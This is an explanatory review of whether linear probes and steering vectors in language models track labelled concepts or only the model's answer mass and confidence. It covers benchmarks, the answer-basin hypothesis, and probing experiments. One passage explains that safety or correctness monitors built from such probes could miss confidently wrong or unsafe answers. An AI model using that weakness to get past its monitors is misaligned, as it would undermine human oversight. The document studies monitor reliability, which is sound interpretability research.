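# Whether linear probes and steering vectors track concepts or only a model's confidence in its answers

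## Probes, steering vectors and why correctness is confounded with confidence

A linear probe is a linear classifier or scorer trained on a language model's internal activations to predict a label, such as whether an answer is correct. A steering vector is a fixed vector added to those activations while the model runs, to change its behaviour. Each defines a direction in the model's activation space, which researchers usually name after the label used to find it, such as truthfulness, safety or bias. In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that many of these names are wrong because the directions follow the probability the model gives each answer. On their account, the directions appear to track concepts because that probability usually agrees with the labels.

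### Activations and linear probes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that often has more than a thousand entries, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer mixes in information from other tokens, and at the end the model converts the last vector into a probability for every token that could come next (Braun, 2025, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*). Each layer adds its output to the vector instead of replacing it, and this running total is called the residual stream. The value of the residual stream at one layer and one token is an activation, a vector h.

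Researchers mostly record h at the last token, because it is the only position where the model can draw on the whole preceding text. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) states this reason explicitly.

To train a probe, they collect activations for many examples and attach a concept label y to each, say 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Logistic regression then fits a direction w and an offset b so that

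p(y = 1 | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

comes out high on the examples with label 1 and low on the others. The dot product w·h measures how far the activation lies along w. A cruder recipe skips the fitting and subtracts one average from another:

w = μ₁ − μ₀

where μ₁ is the mean activation of the examples with label 1 and μ₀ the mean of those with label 0. The score is again w·h. Anything that differs on average between the two groups goes into this w, whether or not the researcher had it in mind.

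Accuracy depends on the cut-off between "correct" and "wrong", so many papers instead report the AUC, the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. A value well below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank negative cases above positive ones.

### Steering vectors

A probe leaves the model as it is. Steering changes the activation at a chosen layer to

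h′ = h + αv

and lets the remaining layers carry on from there. The vector v stays the same for every input, and the number α sets the strength and the sign of the push.

Two works from 2023 did much to establish the practice. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) put short texts into a prompt that asked a model how much of some concept each text contained. They recorded the last activation for each text and took the differences between pairs. They called the direction along which these differences varied most the "reading vector" for the concept. Between 5 and 128 examples were usually enough. They used these vectors to score answers and to push models towards honesty, and took the results as a sign that models "track correctness internally".

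Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, used a tighter design. They took questions with two options, A and B, one of which showed the behaviour they wanted to steer. They appended each letter in turn, recorded the activation at the letter, and averaged the differences over a set D of questions:

v = (1/|D|) Σ [a(question, positive letter) − a(question, negative letter)]

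Here a(·) is the activation at the chosen layer. The result equals the difference between the class means, with every question contributing once to each class. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat model, adding the vector for corrigibility (roughly, accepting correction by humans) raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83 on 50 held-out questions, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. Adding the vector for sycophancy had a much smaller effect, and in the wrong direction, moving the score from 0.63 to 0.60.

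Such failures are common. Braun reviews evidence that steering vectors that work on average have no effect on some inputs and the opposite of the intended effect on others. Any account of what these vectors are has to explain the reversals as well as the successes.

### From a direction to a concept

These names are usually justified by the linear representation hypothesis, popularly understood as the claim that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 2 new papers that used the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025. A strong version of the hypothesis says that all features are represented this way, which is almost certainly false. Some models, for example, arrange the days of the week on a circle. The weak version says that some features are represented this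 way. Lee and colleagues object that nobody can refute the weak version, because a defender can always say that a counterexample wasn't one of the features meant. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats the hypothesis as a family of claims.

Lee and colleagues distinguish between forming a representation and using it. A feature is linearly decodable if some linear function of the activation predicts it. The model uses the representation if changing it produces the matching change in the output. Probes give evidence that a feature is decodable, and interventions such as steering can give evidence that the model uses it. Zou and colleagues had already warned that reading a representation shows only a correlation. In *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) say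 one advantage of steering is that success can make researchers more confident that they have found the right representation for a concept.

A direction can predict a feature, and change it when added to the model's activations, while representing something else, so these two results don't establish that the direction represents the feature. Suppose a variable g agrees with a feature f on all but a fraction δ of the examples. A probe that predicts g with error rate e will predict f with an error rate of at most e + δ. If δ is small, a probe that predicts g well will also appear to detect f, even when the model encodes only g. Steering has the same problem, because pushing along g also changes f wherever the two go together.

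Lee and colleagues describe a case where researchers did notice that they had mislabeled what a model represents. Probes on a small model trained on records of Othello games were only 62–75% accurate at telling black stones from white, but the same kind of probe was 99% accurate at telling the current player's stones from the opponent's. The model had encoded the board in terms of "mine" and "yours". Researchers could notice this mistake because the first probes had low accuracy, but a probe labeled "correctness" may score well even if it tracks confidence instead.

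### What the benchmarks count as correct

Concept labels come from benchmarks, and six of them recur in the experiments on this question.

| Benchmark | Questions | Positive label |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | School science, usually with four options | The option in the answer key |
| GSM8K | School arithmetic word problems, answered freely | The right final number |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects | The option in the answer key |
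| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite a common misconception | The true option |
| BBQ | Short scenes with two people from different social groups | The answer that the text supports |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 multiple-choice questions on seven kinds of safety issue | The option that human checkers accept |

The last two need a closer look, because their labels do not mean quite what "unbiased" and "safe" suggest.

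*BBQ* (Parrish, Chen and colleagues, 2021) presents each scene in two versions. The ambiguous version only introduces the people, and the correct answer is some form of "unknown". The disambiguated version adds facts that point to one person, who is then the correct answer. In one scene, a girl and a boy stay behind after a maths class. The disambiguated version adds that the boy finds the class too easy and the girl is afraid of failing. The correct answer to who is bad at maths is then "the girl", which matches the stereotype. Across the disambiguated questions, the correct answer fits the stereotype half the time and goes against it half the time. Yu and colleagues use these questions with the two people as the only options, so their "unbiased" label marks accurate reading of a short text.

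The labels in *SafetyBench* (2023) also mark correct answers. Zhang, Lei and colleagues drew its questions from existing datasets and school exams, had ChatGPT write more, and had people check them. One question lists ways to keep food from drying out in a microwave and asks which are safe. This tests knowledge of safety but not, as *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) points out, how a model behaves under attack. Zhang and colleagues measured part of this gap by turning 70 hard questions into ordinary requests. GPT-4 answered 79% of the multiple-choice versions correctly and responded safely to 91% of the open-ended ones; for the weakest of the six models, the figures were 23% and 76%. The two scores had a correlation of 0.91 across models, so the correctness labels are related to how models behave.

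In ARC-Challenge, BBQ and SafetyBench, a positive label means that the answer to the question is correct. Anything that tends to accompany correct answers will therefore look like correctness on ARC-Challenge, fairness on BBQ and safety on SafetyBench.

### How confidence can pass for correctness

Models tend to favour right answers. Credence is a general word for how strongly a model favours an answer. There are several ways to measure it, and they may not agree.

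Suppose a model is asked which planet is the hottest, and it gives Venus, the correct answer, a probability of 0.8 and Mercury 0.2. A researcher labels Venus 1 and Mercury 0, records the activation after each answer, and takes the difference between the two activations. That difference contains whatever separates true answers from false ones in this model, but also whatever separates the answer the model favours from the other one. The researcher can't distinguish the two using this pair alone, because the correct answer is also the favoured one.

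A weaker model might put 0.7 on Mercury for the same question, perhaps because Mercury is closest to the Sun. Venus is still labelled correct, but Mercury now has the higher probability. A direction that represents correctness should still score Venus higher, while one that follows credence should score Mercury higher. Only cases like this, where the model favours a wrong answer, can distinguish the two readings.

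When a model is accurate, few questions separate correctness from the model's preference. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice benchmark is roughly the share of questions on which its preferred answer is labelled correct. On the English half of SafetyBench, Zhang and colleagues measured 89% for GPT-4 and 59% for the small Llama 2 Chat model. On questions with two options, a probe that tracked only the model's preference would therefore pick the correct answer exactly as often as the model does. If the model is competent, the probe would score well, and a researcher could easily report that the model represents correctness.

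A little algebra shows how credence gets into the vector. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) formalises the linear representation hypothesis by writing an activation as a sum of concept vectors, h = Σ cᵢ. Let each concept also have a strength xᵢ, so that h = Σ xᵢcᵢ. The difference of class means is then

μ₁ − μ₀ = Σ (x̄ᵢ⁺ − x̄ᵢ⁻) cᵢ

where x̄ᵢ⁺ and x̄ᵢ⁻ are the average strengths of concept i among positive and negative examples. A concept drops out only if its average strength is the same in both groups. Credence is higher among correct answers, so if the model encodes credence linearly at all, its vector stays in the sum. If the model has no linear feature for correctness, credence may be most of what is left, and the direction will classify well all the same.

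Panickssery and colleagues argued that their paired design cancels confounding variables, because the two prompts differ only in the answer. The design does cancel everything the prompts share, such as the topic and wording of the question, but it cannot cancel something that changes with the answer, as credence does. Testing on held-out questions from the same benchmark does not help much, since labels and credence agree there about as often as in training. Control tasks would not help much either, because they catch probes that have merely memorised their labels, whereas a probe that tracks credence has found a real property of the model.

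One early result seems to count against the view that these directions track only confidence. On TruthfulQA, Zou and colleagues used reading vectors to pick the true option in 57–61% of cases, averaged over three sizes of Llama 2 Chat, while picking the option with the highest likelihood was right in 32%. A direction that merely copied that likelihood could not have done so well. But the likelihood of one particular wording is a narrow measure of confidence. When Zou and colleagues instead prompted the same models to rate how truthful each answer was, accuracy was 47%. The result therefore rules out the explanation that the vectors track likelihood alone, but they could still track confidence measured in other ways.

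It is not yet settled whether probes and steering vectors track the label or the model's credence when the two disagree. These disagreements matter most to anyone who uses probes to monitor a model, because a monitor for correctness or safety is most useful when the model strongly favours an answer that is wrong or unsafe. A probe that tracked credence would score those answers highest. Yu and colleagues warn of this problem in bias and safety probes, whose predictions they found could reverse when labels and answer probabilities conflict. Such a probe could still estimate how sure the model is with little compute, provided that its operators knew it was measuring confidence.

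## Answer basins, answer mass and the hypothesis built on them

Testing whether a probe follows a model's confidence requires a measure of that confidence. Yu and colleagues measure it by adding up the probability of every text the model could write that ends in a given answer. They propose that two directions in activation space follow quantities built from these totals, and that steering with a vector built the same way strengthens whichever answer the model already prefers.

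### From continuations to answers

A continuation is a complete text y that the model could write after a question q. Its probability P(y | q) is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given the tokens before it. An arithmetic problem has an enormous number of continuations, and many of them reach the same result by different steps or in different words. Yu and colleagues fix a map φ that sends every continuation to the answer it ends in. The answer basin of an answer a is the set of all continuations that φ sends to a, and the answer mass m(a) is their total probability:

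m(a) = Σ P(y | q), summed over every y with φ(y) = a

Every continuation lands in exactly one basin, so the masses for a question add up to 1.

The most probable text does not always end in the answer with the most mass. Suppose a model has only seven possible continuations. One has probability 0.4 and ends in 17, and the other six have probability 0.1 each and end in 18. If the model always writes its most probable text, it will answer 17, although 18 has a mass of 0.6.

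Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) used this gap to get better answers in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They sampled 40 chains of reasoning per question and took a majority vote over the final answers, which picks the answer with the largest estimated mass. On GSM8K, the vote raised the accuracy of the 540-billion-parameter PaLM model from 56.5% to 74.4%. Weighting each vote by the probability of its chain gave only 59.9%. Sampling already draws probable chains more often, so the weights count the same probability twice, and a few very probable chains can outweigh the rest.

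In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) grouped a model's free-text answers by meaning. In their example, a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy, which grows as probability spreads over more outcomes, is 0.94 for the three strings but 0.33 when the two Paris answers count as one. They called the entropy over meanings semantic entropy and used it to predict when a model would be wrong. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) uses linear probes to predict semantic entropy from a model's hidden states, in some cases before the model has written anything.

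Both the grouping and the idea of reading its statistics from activations predate 2026. Yu and colleagues cite all this work and add the claim that the distribution over answers organises the directions that other researchers have named after concepts.

Answer basins and answer mass both depend on φ. For GSM8K, φ is a simple parser that extracts the final number. Free text is harder because φ has to determine whether two sentences give the same answer. Kuhn and colleagues counted two answers as equivalent if a language-inference model classified each as implying the other, and this matched their own labels in 92.7% of cases on one dataset and 95.5% on another. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, got much worse results when they tested such models on pairs of correct answers that differed greatly in length, such as a three-word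 reply naming Paris and a full sentence naming it as the French capital. The mean similarity was 0.29, where 1 is full agreement. General-purpose text encoders had the opposite problem, with a mean similarity of 0.91 for answers that contradicted each other on the key fact. Hoche and colleagues chose these pairs to expose weaknesses, so the figures are not error rates for ordinary use.

Grouping errors can still change which answer appears most likely. If the correct answer has a mass of 0.6 and a wrong one has 0.4, a rule that splits the correct basin into two basins of 0.3 each makes the wrong answer appear most likely. A rule that merges the correct and wrong basins makes the model look completely certain. Yu and colleagues acknowledge answer grouping as a limitation, and in many of their experiments they avoid the problem by giving the model a fixed list of options.

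### Estimating mass and concentration from samples

Nobody can add up the probabilities of all continuations, so the direct method is to sample K of them and count how many end in each answer. If N(a) samples end in answer a, its estimated mass is N(a)/K. Yu and colleagues drew 64 samples per question to measure concentration on GSM8K.

Suppose that 40 of the 64 samples end in 18, 16 in 20 and 8 in 24. The estimated masses are 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125. Concentration summarises how far the model settles on one answer:

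C2 = Σ m(a)² = 0.625² + 0.25² + 0.125² ≈ 0.469

This is the probability that two independent samples give the same answer. It equals 1 when the model always gives one answer and 1/n when it spreads its probability evenly over n answers. Ecologists have used the same formula since 1949 to measure how much a few species dominate a habitat. The inverse of this probability, about 2.1 here, is the effective number of answers.

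Plugging estimated masses into this formula gives a result that is slightly too high on average, because it also compares each sample with itself. Yu and colleagues count only pairs of different samples:

Ĉ2 = Σ N(a)(N(a) − 1) / (K(K − 1)) = (40·39 + 16·15 + 8·7) / (64·63) ≈ 0.460

This estimate is unbiased, meaning that it averages out to the true concentration over many repetitions. Entropy has no unbiased estimator in general. McCabe and Huang (2026) explain in *SENECA* that the usual entropy estimate runs low because it leaves out answers missing from the sample. Such answers hardly affect C2. One with a mass of 0.01 would have added 0.0001 to the concentration but 0.046 to the entropy.

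Yu and colleagues compare two answers to the same question using the log-mass contrast, log[m(a)/m(b)]. For the top two answers in the example, it is log(0.625/0.25) ≈ 0.916. A contrast of 0 means the masses are equal, and swapping the answers changes the sign.

These estimates are less precise than three decimals imply. With 64 samples, the lead of 40 over 16 is about 3.5 standard errors, but the lead of 16 over 8 is only about 1.7, so a second run could easily tie the lower two answers or reverse their order. An answer with a true mass of 0.01 will be missing from just over half of such runs. When it is missing, its estimated mass is 0 and its log contrast with any other answer has no finite value.

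Concentration also differs from the mass of the top answer because it depends on how the remaining mass is spread. A question with masses of 0.6 and 0.4 has a concentration of 0.52, while one with a top answer at 0.6 and four others at 0.1 each has a concentration of 0.40. The minimum depends on the number of options, since C2 cannot fall below 0.5 with two options but can reach 0.25 with four. SafetyBench mixes questions with two, three and four options, so some of the variation in concentration there may come from the number of options. Neither quantity uses the answer key, so a model that gives the same wrong answer every time has a concentration of 1.

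An answer's mass also depends on how the continuations are sampled and counted. Temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities of the next token, made a large difference to how well semantic entropy worked in tests by Kuhn and colleagues. It can even change which answer has the most mass. Suppose the seven continuations in the example differ only in their first token. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares their probabilities before rescaling them, so the weights become 0.16 for 17 and 6 × 0.01 = 0.06 for 18. The answer 17 now has 73% of the mass, up from 40%. Yu and colleagues sampled at temperature 0.7 in one GSM8K analysis and at 0.8 in another, where they also dropped repeated texts before counting. Dropping repeats lowers the estimate for any answer that the model tends to reach in exactly the same words.

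### Reading mass from option letters

For ARC-Challenge, BBQ and SafetyBench, Yu and colleagues list the options, give each a letter and read the model's score for each letter as the next token. This score is the logit z, the number that the model turns into a probability by exponentiating and rescaling. For one ordering π of the options, the mass of answer aᵢ is

m^π(aᵢ) = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ), summed over the valid letters j

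It follows that zᵢ − zⱼ = log[m^π(aᵢ)/m^π(aⱼ)], so a difference between two logits is a log-mass contrast. One token is enough because φ depends only on the letter under this protocol. Every continuation after "B" belongs to the basin of option B, and the probabilities of these continuations given "B" sum to 1, so the letter's probability equals the basin's mass by construction.

Models also favour certain letters and positions. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) describes the standard remedy, which is to ask the question under several orderings and average the predictions for each option. Using all n! orderings takes 24 runs for four options. Rotating the list so that each option visits each position once takes only four. Yu and colleagues use every ordering for their concentration measurements, and they average logits:

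sᵢ = average of zᵢ over the orderings
m̃(aᵢ) = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ)

Why does this help? Suppose that every logit splits into three pieces:

zᵢ = log m(aᵢ) + c + b(position of aᵢ)

The constant c is the same for all options within an ordering but may differ between orderings, and b is a bonus that depends only on the position, not on the text there. A set of orderings is balanced if every option occupies every position equally often. Averaging over a balanced set gives every option the same average position bonus and the same average c, so sᵢ = log m(aᵢ) + constant. Converting the scores back to masses removes the constant, so m̃(aᵢ) = m(aᵢ).

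If two options have true masses of 0.6 and 0.4, their log contrast is 0.405. Suppose the option listed first gains a bonus of 1. When the heavier option comes first, the contrast is 1.405 and its mass appears to be 0.80. When it comes second, the contrast is −0.595 and its mass appears to be 0.36. Averaging the two contrasts gives 0.405, which recovers the true mass of 0.6 exactly, while averaging the two probabilities gives 0.58. Yu and colleagues prove that, for two options, averaging probabilities distorts the masses but still gives the heavier option the larger one. They use this method in one of their analyses of steering vectors.

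### What the averaging leaves behind

The cancellation is exact only if position effects are separate from content. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) derived the same result for rotations and then checked it in *AnyJev Technical Report*, which describes software that reads decisions from option letters. If logits separated in this way, reversing the list would never change an answer after averaging. Across eleven models and two tasks with 20 options, reversal changed 33% of answers on each task before averaging, and still changed 13.8% on one and 18.3% on the other afterwards. This may be partly because rotating a list leaves most options next to the same neighbours.

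On a task with two options, the rate necessarily fell to zero, because reversing a list of two gives the same pair of orderings. Likewise, any measurement that uses all orderings, as Yu and colleagues' does, cannot depend on the order in which the benchmark printed the options. Their averaged masses could still be wrong, because a model's response to an option may depend on the option's position and the options around it, and these effects may not average out to the same amount for every option.

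Yu and colleagues show that if ε is the largest error remaining in any option's average logit, the log-mass contrast between two options can be off by at most 2ε. Their measured order is therefore certain to be correct if the true contrast is larger than 2ε. With ε = 0.2, the contrast must exceed 0.4, so a pair with masses of 0.6 and 0.4 only just qualifies, at 0.405, and a pair with masses of 0.55 and 0.45 does not, at 0.201. Yu and colleagues do not estimate ε for any model.

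Close pairs are also suspect because a model's choice between them can depend on the order of the options. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) tested whether the choices of 41 models on 12 benchmarks changed when the options were rotated. The changes were concentrated on questions where the top two options had similar probabilities, and a small gap predicted which questions were unstable with a median AUC of 0.85. The paper also found that combining an ordering with its reverse makes choices more stable, partly by settling some questions on the same wrong option. This is a drawback for accuracy, but it may be harmless for measuring mass, since a stable preference for a wrong answer is what separates credence from correctness.

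### Letter scores and free answers

Even a perfectly debiased letter score describes how a model chooses from a list, and the same model may favour a different answer when it writes freely. The simplest mismatch occurs at the first token. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) gives the example of a reply that begins "A possible answer could be C", which the letter protocol counts as A because of its first word. A model may also be likely to begin with "I believe". The valid letters then receive little probability in total, and rescaling hides how little. In their work on AnyJev, Zhang and colleagues therefore report the share of probability that falls on valid letters, which they call "answer mass", a different sense from the one used here. In one model, a formatting fault had pushed this share to 0.000, and the answers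 still looked plausible.

Listing the options also makes the task easier. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model to pick the correct option without seeing the question. It chose correctly on 83% of items in a two-option version of TruthfulQA and on 39% of MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. Reordering the options does not remove the cues that make this possible, because a model can still recognise the text of an option on its own, as *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) observes of legal benchmarks. An option may therefore get some of its letter mass because it looks like a typical correct answer.

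Chandak and colleagues also compared multiple-choice and free-written answers directly, using hard mathematics problems and Qwen2.5-7B, which is from the same family as two of the four models in Yu and colleagues' main experiments. Agreement between the two formats on which problems the model got right was 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most disagreements were problems that the model got right only when given the options. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found a milder effect with news questions. Six chatbots answered the same questions with and without five options, and accuracy was about 11% to 22% higher with them, but the ranking of the models stayed the same.

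These comparisons measure accuracy, not how often the answer with the most mass changes between formats, but they make it risky to assume that it stays the same. This matters for the hypothesis because Yu and colleagues measure mass on prompts that list the options, but record activations for the main probes on these benchmarks on prompts that do not. A probe that succeeds in this setting detects something that holds across both formats, but a probe might fail only because the answer with the most mass differs between the two prompts.

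### The hypothesis

The answer-basin hypothesis makes one claim about activations before the answer, one about activations after it, and one about steering.

Before the answer, let h(q) be the activation at the last token of the prompt. There is a direction w_Q such that, for any two questions q and q′ with different concentrations,

[C2(q) − C2(q′)] · w_Q·[h(q) − h(q′)] > 0

A product of two factors is positive only when both have the same sign, so the inequality means that the question with the higher concentration always has the higher score along w_Q.

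After the answer, let h̄(a) be the average activation at the last token of answer a. When the model writes freely, this is an average over all continuations in the basin. There is a direction w_A such that, for any two answers to the same question with unequal masses,

log[m(a)/m(b)] · w_A·[h̄(a) − h̄(b)] > 0

Under the hypothesis, among answers to the same question, those with more mass have higher average scores along w_A, though individual continuations may not follow this order. An answer with mass 0.9 to one question need not score higher than an answer with mass 0.5 to another.

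Both inequalities concern only order, so a score need not rise in proportion to mass. They also allow no exceptions, so a single pair out of order makes them false. Yu and colleagues call the hypothesis an idealisation and ask how closely real models match it.

The most important part of this claim is that the direction is "shared across questions". Activations have more than a thousand dimensions, and many of the probes are trained on only 100 questions with one pair of answers each. With so few pairs, some direction will almost always order every training pair as labeled, even if the labels are random. Testing on questions outside the training set is therefore the only way to tell whether the direction generalizes.

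Yu and colleagues posit two directions, w_Q and w_A, and fix both for one model, one layer, one way of measuring mass and one way of extracting activations. Neither inequality implies that w_Q and w_A point the same way, or that a direction found with letter scores will work for free generation. The claim that models have a single "credence direction" is therefore stronger than theirs and would need evidence on each of these points.

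The claim about steering uses a vector v built from a set of source pairs. For each pair, one takes the activation difference that points from the answer with less mass to the answer with more, and v is the average of these differences. If w_A exists, v must have a positive component along it, because every difference in the average does. Now add αv to the activations and measure the masses again. The gain of an answer is

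G(a) = log[new mass of a / old mass of a]

and the hypothesis states that, for every positive α,

log[m(a)/m(b)] · [G(a) − G(b)] > 0

The answer that started with more mass gains more in relative terms. Yu and colleagues present this as an additional hypothesis. It does not follow from the existence of w_A, since the layers above the intervention can transform the added vector in complicated ways, and it could be false even if both claims about reading activations are true.

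The new log-mass contrast equals the old one plus G(a) − G(b), and under the claim both terms have the same sign. The contrast can therefore only move away from zero, so the order of the answers never changes and a wrong first choice can't become a right one. If the answers at 0.625 and 0.25 differ in gain by 0.3, their contrast grows from 0.916 to 1.216, and the ratio of their masses from 2.5 to about 3.4. Steering in the positive direction makes the distribution more concentrated, much as a lower temperature does when the model picks a single letter. On a benchmark where the model is mostly right, this would still raise the average probability of the correct answer, and a researcher could mistake it for steering towards truth.

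### Predictions for aligned and conflict pairs

We can compare the hypothesis with the concept reading using two answers to the same question, T with the positive concept label and O with the negative one. They form an aligned pair if T has more mass and a conflict pair if O does. In the earlier example, the model that gave Venus 0.8 produced an aligned pair, and the one that gave Mercury 0.7 produced a conflict pair.

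As with the planets, only conflict pairs can separate the two readings, because w_A must score O higher on those pairs. Concentration doesn't distinguish the two kinds of pair, because masses of 0.9 and 0.1 give C2 = 0.82 whichever answer is correct. A probe that reads only concentration before the answer will therefore give a confident mistake the same score as an equally confident success.

The hypothesis also predicts that the direction found in training depends on the mix of aligned and conflict pairs. A researcher who wants a correctness direction averages h̄(T) − h̄(O) over the training pairs. If all the pairs are aligned, every difference points towards greater mass, and the average is the vector v. If all are conflict pairs, every difference points towards smaller mass. The direction should then be reversed and score wrong answers higher on most new questions that the model gets right,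 even though the training labels are correct. In a mixed set, the mass components partly or fully cancel. If they are all the same size, a training set with 80% aligned pairs keeps 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 of that component, and an evenly split set keeps none. An ordinary benchmark on which the model does well resembles the 80% case, which would explain why probes trained on it appear to work.

| Test | If the direction follows mass | If the direction follows the label |
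|---|---|---|
| Score an aligned pair | T scores higher | T scores higher |
| Score a conflict pair | O scores higher | T scores higher |
| Score two wrong answers with unequal masses | The one with more mass scores higher | No consistent difference |
| Train on conflict pairs instead of aligned ones | The direction reverses | The direction stays the same |
| Add a vector built from aligned pairs to a question with an aligned pair | T gains more | T gains more |
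| Add the same vector to a question with a conflict pair | O gains more | T gains more |

Yu and colleagues report reversals of this kind for probes on several benchmarks and for steering in one model.

The hypothesis's claim about concentration would fail if no direction ordered unseen questions by concentration better than chance. Its claim about mass would fail if no direction ordered the answers to unseen questions by mass better than chance. The steering claim would fail if a vector pointing towards greater mass helped the answer with less mass at least as much as the one with more. Each test needs pairs whose gaps are larger than the measurement error, because that error could reverse the order of a closer pair.

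A direction might also carry both signals. Suppose that the difference in score between T and O is

β·log[m(T)/m(O)] + γ

with β for the pull of mass and γ for the pull of the label, both positive. Aligned pairs always come out in favour of T. Conflict pairs come out in favour of T when the gap is small and in favour of O once it exceeds γ/β. With β = 1 and γ = 0.5, a conflict pair with a contrast of −0.3 scores +0.2, and one with a contrast of −0.916 scores −0.416. A reversal on pairs with very large gaps is therefore compatible with a real signal for correctness that mass happened to outweigh. Ruling that out requires conflict pairs with a range of gaps.

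The inequalities require w_Q and w_A to exist, but a model that contains both could also have a third direction that represents correctness and ranks T above O on every conflict pair. The paper's subtitle, "We Are Not Probing or Steering Concepts", goes further than the formal hypothesis. It would be wrong about any probe that keeps choosing the correct answer when the model strongly favours another, even if all three inequalities held.

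## Probing experiments that separate labels from answer mass

Yu and colleagues tested both claims about reading activations on Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters and Gemma-3 models with 4 and 12 billion. All four are base models, trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. The concentration probes read the activations at the last token of the question, while the mass probes read them at the last token of a candidate answer placed after the question.

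### Concentration before the answer

For GSM8K, Yu and colleagues estimated concentration from 64 generated solutions per question, trained a linear probe on 500 questions and tested it on 200 others. For BBQ and SafetyBench, they predicted the letter-based concentration from prompts without the options, using ridge regression, a linear regression that penalises large weights. They tested on 5,512 questions for BBQ and 2,667 for SafetyBench.

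Ordering accuracy is the share of pairs of test questions that the probe orders correctly, and guessing gives 50%. The rank correlation compares the probe's whole ranking with the measured one. It is 0 for unrelated rankings and 1 for identical ones.

| Model | GSM8K | BBQ | SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.8%, 0.68 | 70.5%, 0.58 | 68.0%, 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 77.6%, 0.72 | 73.9%, 0.66 | 68.0%, 0.52 |
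| Gemma-3-4B | 75.5%, 0.70 | 63.5%, 0.38 | 70.4%, 0.57 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 78.2%, 0.75 | 74.5%, 0.68 | 63.4%, 0.39 |

Every probe's direction orders unseen questions by concentration better than chance. None comes close to satisfying the hypothesis's strict inequality, since the probes misorder between 22% and 37% of pairs. Some of these errors are unavoidable, because many questions have nearly the same concentration and 64 samples can't rank them reliably.

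The probes in *Semantic Entropy Probes* had already separated high from low semantic entropy in 2024, with an AUC between 0.7 and 0.95 at the end of the answer and slightly lower values at the end of the prompt. In a check that the concentration experiment lacks, Kossen, Han and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B TriviaQA questions with an added passage from which it could easily work out the answer. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's scores fell too, although it had not been trained on prompts with passages. If the probe had learned only which topics or types of question are hard, its scores would probably have changed little. The passage also changes the activations in other ways, so this is good but not conclusive evidence that the probe tracks semantic entropy.

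### Predicting correctness from the question alone

A probe at the same position can also learn to predict whether the coming answer will be right. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) built such probes for six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They recorded the activation at the end of each TriviaQA question, let the model answer at temperature 0, and subtracted the mean activation before wrong answers from the mean before right ones. On new trivia questions, the resulting direction predicted correct answers with an AUC of 0.73 to 0.83. It also worked on questions about which country a city is in (0.73 to 0.88) and when a notable person was born (0.68 to 0.83). On the math problems in GSM8K, it was close to guessing, at 0.50 to 0.60.

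Because the model hasn't answered yet, such a probe can at best estimate how often the model gets questions like this right, and concentration is an obvious candidate for what it reads. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found some signs of this. Some models replied "I don't know" despite instructions to give an answer, and those questions had the lowest scores, below those the models answered incorrectly. For one model, the highest-scoring birth-year questions included Charles Darwin's and Albert Einstein's, which it got right, and A. A. Milne's, which it put ten years late. The researchers suggest that the direction may represent confidence, but they took only one answer per question, so they couldn't check whether questions that a model consistently gets wrong score as high as those it consistently gets right.

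Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, sampled up to 50 answers per problem and trained probes to predict the share that were correct, which this report calls the mass of the correct answer. On competition mathematics problems, the rank correlation between the predicted and actual shares was 0.40 to 0.64. Probes at the same point were much better at predicting how difficult human students had found the problems, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.87. For GPT-OSS-20B, the correlation with the model's own success rate fell from 0.58 to 0.40 as the researchers let it reason for longer. One plausible reason is that a model that reasons at length has not settled on its answer when the prompt ends.

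These results suggest that the concentration probes may instead detect the question's difficulty or type. Several experiments show how much of a probe's performance such information can explain.

- Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, gave the questions to a separate text encoder with only 22.7 million parameters. Without any access to Llama-3-8B, it predicted which questions Llama would get right with an AUC of 0.67 to 0.83 on six datasets.
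- Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained a classifier on text embeddings of the questions. It beat the probe on new TriviaQA questions for five of the six models.
- Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked models to write the conclusions of logic problems. Four measures of difficulty, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt, predicted success on new kinds of problem better than any probe that read the activations before the answer.

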